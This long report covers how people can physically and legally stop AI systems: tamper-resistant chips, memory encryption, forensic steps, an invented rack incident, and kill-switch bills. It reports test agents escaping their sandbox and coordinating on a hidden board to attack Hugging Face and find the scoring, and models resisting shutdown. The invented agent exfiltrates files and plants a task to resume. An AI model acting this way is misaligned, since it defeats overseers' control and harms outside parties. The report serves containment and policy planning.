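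Neither staff nor intruders can alter an HC1's main weights, even with physical access to the chip. Cutting the power doesn't erase the weights, so the model can restart without a checkpoint. But nobody can correct the weights if the model turns out to have a dangerous flaw. Staff could try an adapter or switch the chip off, but replacing the model would take about two months instead of tens of minutes. Adapters can also change the model's behaviour, so operators would have to control who can load one.

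These chips may become more common. In August, AMD agreed to buy Taalas, and it plans to develop systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). According to the German article *AMD-Aktie* (2026), AMD announced on 17 November that the purchase was complete but gave no date for the first products.

### What memory encryption prevents

Companies that run their models on rented servers can use confidential computing, which is meant to stop the servers' owner from reading or altering the models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes two protections for the host's memory. The hardware encrypts the contents with keys that the server's operating system never has, and it detects tampering, such as corrupting the data or replacing it with an old copy.

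*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the processor itself encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. A technician who removed a module would find only scrambled data. The usual method, AES, works on blocks of 16 bytes, each of which can hold eight bfloat16 weights. In the modes that memory systems commonly use, changing one encrypted bit scrambles the whole block when the processor decrypts it. The technician therefore couldn't choose a weight's new value, and the tampering check should detect the attempt.

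*CloakLM* (2026) states that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs restrict access to their built-in memory but leave the model weights in it unencrypted, because encryption would slow every read too much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about Hopper but says that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, does encrypt this memory, though it does not report testing one. Some Blackwell cards have their memory in separate chips outside the processor's package, where a technician could reach the connections more easily. NVIDIA's release notes for one of these cards, the RTX PRO 6000, say that the GPU encrypts data passing between the processor and the memory.

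The disagreement makes little practical difference to a technician with ordinary tools. Gu and colleagues note that probing the memory inside a GPU's package would mean opening the package, with a high chance of destroying the chip. They don't count such attacks among those confidential computing is meant to stop. The cables and circuit-board tracks between chips are easier to tap, so the newer systems also encrypt the data that travels over them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a rack in which this protection covers 72 GPUs and the links between them.

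Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker can unplug a GPU, and point out that confidential computing does not guarantee that a service will keep running. A data centre's engineers can therefore still cut the power to a customer's model, but they have to ask the customer to change its weights.

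## Confirming the result, keeping evidence and restarting

After cutting a cable or opening a breaker, an engineer still has to check whether the AI system has stopped. By 23 July 2026, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of models behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. They then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. They may have missed it earlier because it had little traffic.

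### Checking from outside the system

The machine's screen is weak evidence, because whatever went wrong may have changed what it displays. The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that intruders who control the core of an operating system can make it return false data, even to an investigator's own tools. An AI agent with administrator access could do the same. Staff therefore need measurements that don't pass through the machine's software.

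| Signal | What staff should find | How it can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw at the rack's supply | Close to zero after a power cut | Batteries in the rack are feeding the servers, or the meter covers only one of two circuits |
| Traffic at the network switch | Nothing on any of the machine's ports | The machine is using another connection, or is computing without sending anything |
| Current in a robot's motors | Zero in every joint | The brakes are holding the arm, so the motors need no current but still have power available |
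| Physical inventory | The removed card is in a locked store | Another replica has taken over the card's work |

A power reading is hard to interpret without an earlier one to compare it with. Suppose a server draws 10 kW when busy and 2.5 kW when idle. A fall to 2.5 kW could mean that the model's program has ended, or only that nobody is sending requests. Sending a test request would show which is true.

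NIST advises pulling a power cord from the back of the computer instead of the wall, since the cord may lead to a battery unit that would keep the computer running. It also notes that some wireless adapters search for another access point when they lose the first. Staff who switch off one access point could see its traffic stop while the machine reconnects through another one nearby.

Two different signals together are much harder to misread than one. If the network ports carry no traffic but the server still draws 10 kW, its accelerators are probably still computing. An electrician can measure both the voltage and the current supplied to a robot's motors, which would reveal an arm that is resting on its brakes with the power still on.

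### Speed against evidence

A power cut erases volatile memory, which may hold the only record of what an agent was doing and why. This memory can include the text of the agent's conversation, its recent commands and its open connections. The weights are worth copying only if somebody may have altered them while the model was running. Sites can reduce the loss by sending copies of their logs to a separate server in advance, which also makes the logs harder to tamper with.

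NIST recommends collecting volatile data in the order below. The right-hand column applies the list to a server that runs an AI agent.

| Order | Data | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network connections | Other machines where the agent may have started jobs |
| 2 | Login sessions | Accounts the agent is using |
| 3 | Contents of memory | The conversation and recent commands |
| 4 | Running processes | Programs the agent has started |
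| 5 | Open files | Data the agent was reading or changing |
| 6 | Network configuration | Routes out of the building that nobody intended |
| 7 | Operating system time | Clock errors that would confuse a comparison of logs |

The reasoning in NIST's guide still holds, although the guide is old enough to discuss floppy disks. Connections can time out while an investigator is doing something else, whereas network settings seldom change. *Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) puts the processor's registers and cache first, but those change too quickly for an engineer at a rack to save, so NIST's list is more practical here.

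Collecting evidence also changes it, because every program an investigator runs uses some of the machine's memory. NIST recommends running small, trusted tools from write-protected media and recording each command.

If staff can disconnect a machine completely, they can often contain it without losing the data in its memory. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tells organisations in its *Ransomware Response Checklist* to isolate infected machines first and to power them down only if they can't disconnect them. (Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files for ransom.) CISA also advises staff to coordinate by telephone, in case the attacker is reading their messages. The same precaution is sensible with an AI agent that has access to the company's email or chat.

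Brezinski and Killalea warn that disconnecting a machine from the network can trigger a "deadman switch", a program that wipes evidence when it loses the connection. An isolated agent can also keep deleting files on its own machine. Switching the machine off is better than isolating it if the damage is local and continuing, if staff can't find every connection, or if somebody is in danger. With a robot, people can often avoid choosing between the two by using the emergency stop, which usually leaves the computer on.

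When staff do have to turn a machine off, they must choose between an orderly shutdown and pulling the power cord. An orderly shutdown closes files properly, but it may delete temporary files and let malicious programs remove their traces. Pulling the cord preserves temporary files but can corrupt any files that are open. NIST generally prefers an orderly shutdown where a sudden one could corrupt data, unless the temporary files matter or staff suspect that malicious software is set to act at shutdown.

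Afterwards, one person should take charge of the evidence, photograph and label each item, and log everyone who handles it. Investigators then work on copies and use checksums to show that the copies match the originals. A court case could keep the original hardware out of use for years, which is very expensive for a server full of accelerators.

CISA recommends capturing the memory of only a sample of the affected machines. On an AI service, one replica's memory would show which programs were running on all the replicas, but each replica has its own conversations, so the sample has to include the one that triggered the alarm.

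### What two preparedness reports recommend

In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an AI incident should trigger an emergency response. They want AI developers to set out in advance who must act on a warning, hold regular exercises, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also say governments should agree on a definition of loss of control and consider making developers report incidents. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects the problem, a risk that having a breaker within reach doesn't address.

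*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) focuses on what happens after detection. The response has two steps, containment and threat neutralisation. Containment stops the system from operating freely, for instance by cutting off its computers, network or electricity. Threat neutralisation then removes the cause, and has to come before anyone relaxes the containment, since otherwise the incident can start again. Recovery repairs the damage, including any caused by the containment itself.

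The framework recommends different kinds of containment for different causes:

- **Accidents**, such as several AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, call for circuit-breakers. These act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt share trading when prices plunge.
- **Adversarial incidents**, in which an AI system works against its operators, call for escalation. People authorise each step and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

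Gruetzemacher grades containment measures by the harm they cause. Those confined to one data centre are in the lowest class, and shutting down power grids is in the highest. The harm from a measure should be roughly in proportion to the harm it prevents. If somebody tampers with a circuit-breaker, it should leave the system disconnected.

Staff at a server rack would struggle to apply the distinction between accidents and adversaries, because an agent that ignores a stop command may be resisting or may never have received it. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, although escalation depends on both. Until staff know the cause, the cautious course is to treat the incident as adversarial and keep the machine isolated, since the delay does little harm when only one rack is involved.

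The framework's steps resemble those in a computer-security guide that NIST replaced in 2025 with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management*. The new guide advises organisations to prepare for incidents throughout their everyday risk management.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials and recommended a response to an AI crisis. A data centre also needs a simpler, hands-on drill in which a technician isolates a real rack, times each step and checks the meters.

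### Restarting without repeating the incident

A problem can return when a service is restarted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents in tests that used an internal service, meant to supply them with software, as a message board. Their activity made the service fail on 4 July. Staff took it offline, saved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement, which cleared the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had regained internet access and set up a new board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

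A team inside OpenAI had noticed the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July failure did not know how important it was, so missing evidence was not the main problem. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, quotes the security specialist Jake Williams, who called it negligent to continue without extra monitoring. IANS recommends investigating an agent's behaviour before restoring its access.

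Which checkpoint to trust depends on what went wrong. If a fault or an intruder altered the running copy, staff can reload the newest checkpoint that matches its recorded checksum. If the model learned the bad behaviour in training, a checkpoint with a matching checksum can still contain it, so staff need one from before the behaviour began. That date can be hard to establish. At OpenAI, an agent left the first message on 12 May, more than seven weeks before the service failed. A checkpoint from June might have looked safe in early July, but the model that later set up the new board had trained during those weeks.

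Before turning the power back on, staff have to stop schedulers and timers from loading the old version, because software that replaces failed machines would otherwise load it. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and blocked the test from launching. Its staff also deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Leftover accounts and keys matter even if the original model never runs again. On 19 July, agents using a different model found key material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

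Hardware that people have opened, moved or repaired needs its own checks:

1. Compare the serial numbers and cabling with the inventory and the photographs.
2. Start the machine with its network unplugged, and test the memory and processors at full load for several hours, because some faults appear only when parts are hot.
3. Load the checkpoint and compare its checksum with a record from another machine.
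4. Ask the model a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with those from an unaltered server. Small differences in wording may come from rounding, but a drop in correct answers needs an explanation.
5. Connect the machine to a restricted network and watch it before giving it real work.

This resembles the "safe mode" that Gruetzemacher recommends for systems returning to service. A robot should go through similar checks in an empty, fenced area, starting with its emergency stop. Its configuration should record any sensor that staff removed or moved.

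OpenAI's new plan specifies who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The company now approves restarts one workload at a time, and did not automatically clear even lower-risk security tests. A smaller operator could require signatures from the engineer who tested the hardware, the investigator who found the cause, and a manager who accepts the remaining risk. None of the three should be the person under pressure to restore the service. For power stations, Gruetzemacher suggests that restarting after an emergency shutdown should require two people to prove their identity on site. A lock that needs two keys would likewise require two people to be present to restart a rack.

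### An invented incident on one rack

In this invented incident, a company uses an AI agent to process invoices. The agent runs on a rack of four servers, each with one replica of the model. The rack has no batteries of its own. Each server draws 10 kW when busy and 2.5 kW when idle.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 14:02 | An alarm reports that server 3 is sending files to an unapproved outside address. |
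| 14:05 | The duty engineer phones a technician in the building, because the agent can read the company's chat. The engineer also turns off automatic replacement, so that no other rack starts a new copy. |
| 14:09 | The technician photographs the rack and unplugs its data cables. The switch shows no traffic on those ports. |
| 14:12 | The rack still draws 17.5 kW. The engineer checks a second switch and finds server 3 sending files through a maintenance connection. |
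| 14:14 | The technician unplugs the maintenance cables, and both switches go quiet. |
| 14:16 | The technician saves server 3's connections and login sessions. One connection leads to a rented cloud server, where the engineer finds a job that the agent started and cancels it. |
| 14:22 | The technician starts copying server 3's main memory. |
| 14:44 | The copy finishes, and the technician saves the remaining items on NIST's list. |
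| 14:50 | The technician pulls every power cord from the backs of the servers. The meters on both of the rack's circuits read zero, and a test request gets no reply. |
| 15:10 | The technician labels server 3's drives and locks them away. |
| Tuesday | Investigators learn that the agent could not open some attachments and was sending them, with other files, to a conversion website. They also find a task on the old drives that would have resumed the upload at 2:00 on Wednesday. |
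| Wednesday 9:00 | Staff start server 3 with new drives and no network, and test the hardware for four hours. |
| 13:00 | They load the checkpoint, which matches its checksum, and give the agent copies of the same invoices on a restricted network. |
| Thursday 10:00 | Three people sign the approval, and server 3 returns to work without general internet access. The other servers follow on Monday, after the same tests. |

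The power reading at 14:12 exposed the false sign of success. Three idle servers and one busy one would draw

3 × 2.5 kW + 10 kW = 17.5 kW,

so one server was still working after the data ports had gone quiet. Copying the memory took 22 minutes because server 3 had 2,000 GB of it and the technician's equipment could save 1.5 GB a second. The technician did not copy the other servers' memory, so the company lost any conversations there that it had not logged.

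The investigators found nothing wrong with the weights, so staff could reload the same model. They changed its permissions instead, and told it to ask for help with attachments it couldn't open. In Wednesday's first 20 trials, the agent asked for help every time. But an agent that still misbehaved in 5% of trials would pass 20 in a row with a probability of

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Staff therefore ran 100 trials, which such an agent would pass only about 0.6% of the time.

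Cutting the power at 14:09 would have ended the upload five minutes sooner and, at 100 megabytes a second, kept about 30 GB of files inside the company. But it would also have erased the list of connections that led the engineer to the job on the cloud server. If the files had been medical records, the technician should probably have cut the power anyway.

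## Copies, distant machines and the authority to intervene

The technician in the invoice incident could isolate the rack because the company owned it, knew where it was and had somebody in the building. An engineer trying to stop a larger system may have none of these advantages. Physical control of a deployed AI system depends on five conditions:

- People know which machines the system runs on.
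- They can reach those machines.
- The machines are few enough to deal with in the time available.
- Somebody has the authority to act.
- The harm from stopping the machines is bearable.

The table applies these conditions to a robot that carries its own model, a chatbot that one company runs in its own data centres, and a model whose weights anyone can download.

| Condition | One robot | One company's data centres | A downloadable model |
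|---|---|---|---|
| Known machines | Yes | Yes, if the company's records are complete | No |
| Reachable | Usually | Yes, by staff at each site | Only some; others are in private homes or abroad |
| Few enough | One machine | Perhaps dozens of buildings | Possibly thousands of copies, and rising |
| Authority | The owner | The company, or a government where the law allows it | Each copy's owner; no single government covers them all |
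| Bearable harm | The robot's work stops | Other customers may lose service | Small for one copy, enormous for a measure that reaches them all |

The robot meets all five conditions if somebody can stop it safely. A robot whose model runs in a distant data centre does not meet all five, and the same model may be controlling other robots at the same time.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told USA Today that stopping an AI in a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy". People could pull a plug, cut the power or block its internet access. But as Vox points out, models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres. Suppose a company has 20 sites, and the staff at each have a 98% chance of finding and stopping every copy there. If the sites' chances are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is

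0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%.

The chance that at least one copy kept running would be one in three. In July, OpenAI's staff missed a version of the model they were trying to shut down, even while searching their own company's systems.

A downloadable model fails most of the conditions. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Taalas builds into its chips, takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per weight. Over a home connection that carries 100 megabits a second, sending a copy takes

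16 × 8 × 1,000 megabits ÷ 100 megabits a second = 1,280 seconds, or about 21 minutes.

If 10,000 people have the model and 100 teams of inspectors each visit one person a day, visiting everyone would take 100 days. In that time, a single owner could send out more than 6,000 new copies.

Larger models are easier to control because fewer people can run them. Running Kimi K3 on AMD hardware takes eight data-centre GPUs, and a government is more likely to find machines like that than laptops. However, the checkpoint fits on a single 2 TB drive, which anyone could hide during an inspection.

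### An agent on one site, its target on another

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began when two of OpenAI's advanced models got past the network restrictions in an internal test of their hacking skills, according to Fox News. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated in August. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that most were trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test, whereas Semafor had reported that the models wanted the answer sheets.

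Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could have dealt with the whole incident from its own buildings. OpenAI ran the models, so its staff could stop the agents from making decisions by cutting the power or the network at its own sites, but they had no physical control over Hugging Face's servers. If an agent had left a program running there, or copied a password that still worked, Hugging Face's staff would have had to find it. They could disconnect their own machines, but they couldn't switch off the agents attacking them.

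An agent can also keep running without the model it started with, because its program, or "harness", can switch to another company's model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness may have only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet, often across several computers. He therefore believes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that a kill switch worked.

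If companies can recognise the agent, each can take the less drastic steps of cancelling its account and refusing its requests. But even an internet shutdown would not stop a harness running on the same computer as a downloaded model, though it would cut the harness off from other machines.

Some models have also resisted being shut down in tests, according to Semafor.

### Keeping track of the machines

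Governments that wanted to halt a dangerous AI would need to prepare long before an emergency. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists measures that would help and grades how ready the technology is. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, "medium" that the measure needs significant work, and "low" that nobody has a working prototype. The table gives some of the measures that affect physical control.

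| Measure | Readiness | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Track chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High | Shows where the machines are |
| Inspect data centres regularly | High | Shows whether the records are correct |
| Build location checks into chips | Low | Shows whether chips have moved |
| Move AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium | Leaves fewer places to reach |
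| Monitor or restrict computing at data centres | High | Lets authorities limit or stop the work there |
| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low | Extends control to small machines |
| Limit the release of downloadable models | High | Keeps copies from spreading |
| Make models that run only on particular hardware | Low | Makes a leaked copy hard to use |

These grades leave out politics. Inspecting data centres requires no new technology, but a country that suspects its rivals of cheating may refuse to let inspectors in. Tracking chips also gets harder the longer governments wait, because more of them will already be in unknown places.

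In an emergency, Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI confined to data centres, which agrees with Vermeer's remark. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure that anyone could shut it down. Investigators might trace copies through their internet addresses, but this could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". Slowing the spread beforehand would be easier. For example, cloud providers and online banks could make it harder for an AI to rent computers or earn money by checking that their customers are real people.

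All three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its policy research calls building an "off switch" for AI development the most viable way to avoid catastrophe. A halt of this kind would restrict the training of new models everywhere, and perhaps some research, so it is much broader than stopping one misbehaving system.

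Readers who reject that goal may still accept that a government can't inspect or switch off machines it doesn't know about. But the surveillance would be a real drawback. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, including internationally. They argue that waiting would be worse, because controlling a dangerous model after its release would require far more intrusive measures, such as monitoring people's home computers.

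### Three ways to stop an AI everywhere

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do if an AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. It covers only measures that might work globally and that the country could take quickly and on its own. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, though Vermeer considers them likely to be a critical part of any overall strategy.

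#### A nuclear pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its strongest, the field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. In a wire 1 cm long, that gives

50,000 volts per metre × 0.01 metres = 500 volts,

enough to ruin many small components. Longer wires pick up more. However, a building with metal walls and no windows reduces the field about tenfold, and concrete and masonry help too. Vermeer expects large data centres to be especially well shielded by their construction. The pulse could therefore cripple the power grid and people's unprotected equipment while leaving much of the AI's hardware intact.

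One explosion would also cover too little ground. The field exceeds three quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so treating even a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

The atmosphere would need time to recover after each explosion, and nobody knows how long. Other nuclear powers would probably take the first explosions for the start of a war and might respond with nuclear weapons of their own. Even if they did not respond, the AI might restart from backups while people struggled to restore their electricity. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable, and that cutting the power to a data centre or region would be better where authorities can identify the AI's machines.

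#### An internet shutdown

Disconnecting the internet would be meant to stop an AI from copying itself further and to keep its copies from working together. Vermeer examines three methods:

- **Withdrawing routes.** Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone networks all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these networks are probably outside the United States, and automatic safeguards might reverse the change.
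- **Disabling the domain name system.** This system converts the names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would probably go on working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Disconnecting cables and exchanges.** The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still carry some.

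The domain name system looks like the easiest target for the United States because many of its operators are American and the rest are in allied countries. But it is a poor target because it exists mainly for people's convenience. A person who can't look up a website's address usually can't reach the site, but a capable AI could have saved the addresses it needs.

None of the three methods removes an AI from the machines it already occupies. After a global shutdown, people would have to find and erase its copies without using the internet to coordinate, while telephones, payments and emergency services might be failing.

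#### AI against AI

Vermeer also discusses using other programs against the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same computers and use up processing power, leaving less for the AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the AI and delete them.

These programs would do less physical damage than a nuclear pulse. A hunter program could also use whole data centres, while the AI it was chasing would have to steal computing power. But the hunter would need enough freedom to adapt to a clever opponent, and more freedom would make it harder to control. A kill switch in the digital vermin would make them easier to clean up, but the AI might find the switch and use it.

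Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but nobody has built them for this purpose and he calls them highly speculative. He suggests combining measures, perhaps starting with the AI tools and then shutting down the internet to contain whatever was left. Tools that travel over the internet would have to do so before the shutdown.

His doubts about global measures are consistent with what he said about single buildings, because the doubts concern a hypothetical AI that has spread worldwide and can survive without human maintainers. Such an AI would be far more independent than the agents in the Hugging Face attack. He recommends that countries plan joint responses to it in advance, but puts most weight on preventing it from arising. Joint planning would also make more measures possible, because many governments, each acting locally, could reach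 machines that no single government can.

### An order that needed no one at the hardware

In June 2026, the US government took two AI models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, out of use without physical access to their hardware. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw the models, its two most advanced, and that they returned on 1 July. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, attributed the restrictions to the models' cybersecurity abilities, according to Arab48's *مشروع قانون أميركي يقترح "زر قتل" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026).

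Under the order, Anthropic could stop offering two models and leave its others running, whereas cutting the power to a data centre would have stopped everything inside. One instruction also covered every site where the company offered the two models. Restoring them after 19 days did not require anyone to test hardware or replace damaged parts.

The order worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models and obeyed. If thousands of people had already downloaded the weights, withdrawing the models would not have affected those copies. An order to withdraw a model from customers also doesn't necessarily stop the developer from running it internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so taking a product off the market would not have stopped them.

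The two kinds of control can support each other. A government that doubts a company's word can send inspectors to check the power readings and network traffic, and can cut the power if the company refuses to act. It would need legal authority for each step.

### Who may order a stop

The European Union and the US Congress have approached this authority in different ways.

| Measure | Who decides to stop the system | Status in early December 2026 |
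|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | Law, but not yet in application |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The US secretary of homeland security, in an emergency | Bill in a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company that develops the model | Bill; an attempt to fast-track it failed in September |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. A recruitment program could stop ranking candidates, but a machine that balances might need to sit down first. Article 14 doesn't require the button to cut the power, and it doesn't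 itself give a government the right to press it. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The US Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the government order AI systems to be stopped. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" incident. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down.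 The bill would exempt personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event would count, provided that they happened outside structured testing:

- somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down the system;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
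- the system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from the controls meant to monitor it or shut it down;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Officials would therefore not have to wait for deaths or large losses, but the action must be proportionate to the incident. The secretary would also consider milder measures for the bill's rules, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version.

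After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had acted. Officials would then check the result through audits, operating data, on-site inspections or other forensic methods. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

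Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act and how would it work?* explains that the Act would not give Homeland Security direct access to companies' servers. An attacker would therefore have no central government switch to take over, but the government would depend on a company's staff to find and stop every copy of an AI system.

Fines for disobeying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day. A company that earned $500 million a year from its model would make about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would be ruinous. A company that earned $50 billion a year would make about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than to stop. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene.

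The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue about whether the test exempts the attack. The bill defines red-teaming, a form of testing that imitates an attacker, as happening in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". Even if the test doesn't exempt the attack, the bill may not cover a model that nobody outside the company can use.

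Downloadable models are another gap, because a developer can stop inference on its own machines but not on other people's. The bill requires the secretary to consider how companies make their weights available when updating the definitions of who and what it covers, but it does not specify how the rules should treat open models.

Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, and would let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, did so, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

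### Arguments over a government power

The best argument for letting governments order a shutdown is that companies may have too little incentive to do it themselves. Shutting down a data centre interrupts work unrelated to the dangerous agent, and customers may complain or sue. Vermeer told USA Today that if the people responsible for a switch are not liable for failing to use it, it may never be rational for them to use it. A government order could force a company to accept a loss that protects everyone else. Making companies liable for the damage would also change the incentive, and would leave the decision with people who know the system.

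One supporter of the bill says in a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their models. Another predicts that companies able to stop their agents will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. If so, companies would have a reason to build the controls without a law, but the law would still matter for those that didn't. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told Nextgov/FCW (*Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026) that the Hugging Face attack could be the first in a series of escalating accidents.

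The hardest objection for supporters to answer is that a government may not know enough, soon enough, to use a kill switch well. Vermeer thinks government staff would find it harder than the operator to act quickly and to be fairly sure that using the switch is necessary. The bill gives companies up to 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it, which is far too slow if an agent is copying itself from machine to machine. OpenAI's incident became public ten days after the agents broke into Hugging Face. A government would need live reports or its own monitoring to order a stop in time.

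In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute says that as models become more powerful, people find it harder to understand why they act as they do. The institute wants compulsory audits of all the leading developers. Audits could give officials some of the knowledge they would need before ordering a shutdown, but a past audit wouldn't show what an agent is doing when officials have to decide.

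Paul objected that Kennedy's proposal was too broad. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and suggested that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. The House bill's thresholds of $100 million and $500 million would exempt most medical software, but a hospital whose program relies on a large company's model could still lose it during a shutdown. Moving users to an earlier version, as the bill suggests, could help if the hospital had already tested that version.

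Derek Bambauer, another law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that the House bill could make foreign AI models more attractive. He also warned that a shutdown could remove AI systems that find and repair software flaws. An order during a cyberattack might then disable some of the systems defending against it as well as the one carrying it out. This risk is a good reason to block a single account, as the bill allows, rather than shut down a whole model, but officials under pressure may not know which account to block.

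Neither bill is close to becoming law. The House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Lieu wants a vote before then. If he doesn't get one, he can reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers and he will chair the House Democrats' caucus. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects both parties to show interest in AI safety but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

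President Trump is the main obstacle. He has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Giella (2026) recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that before the elections he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. In September he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord that relies mainly on voluntary measures, including safety checks by internal and external auditors.
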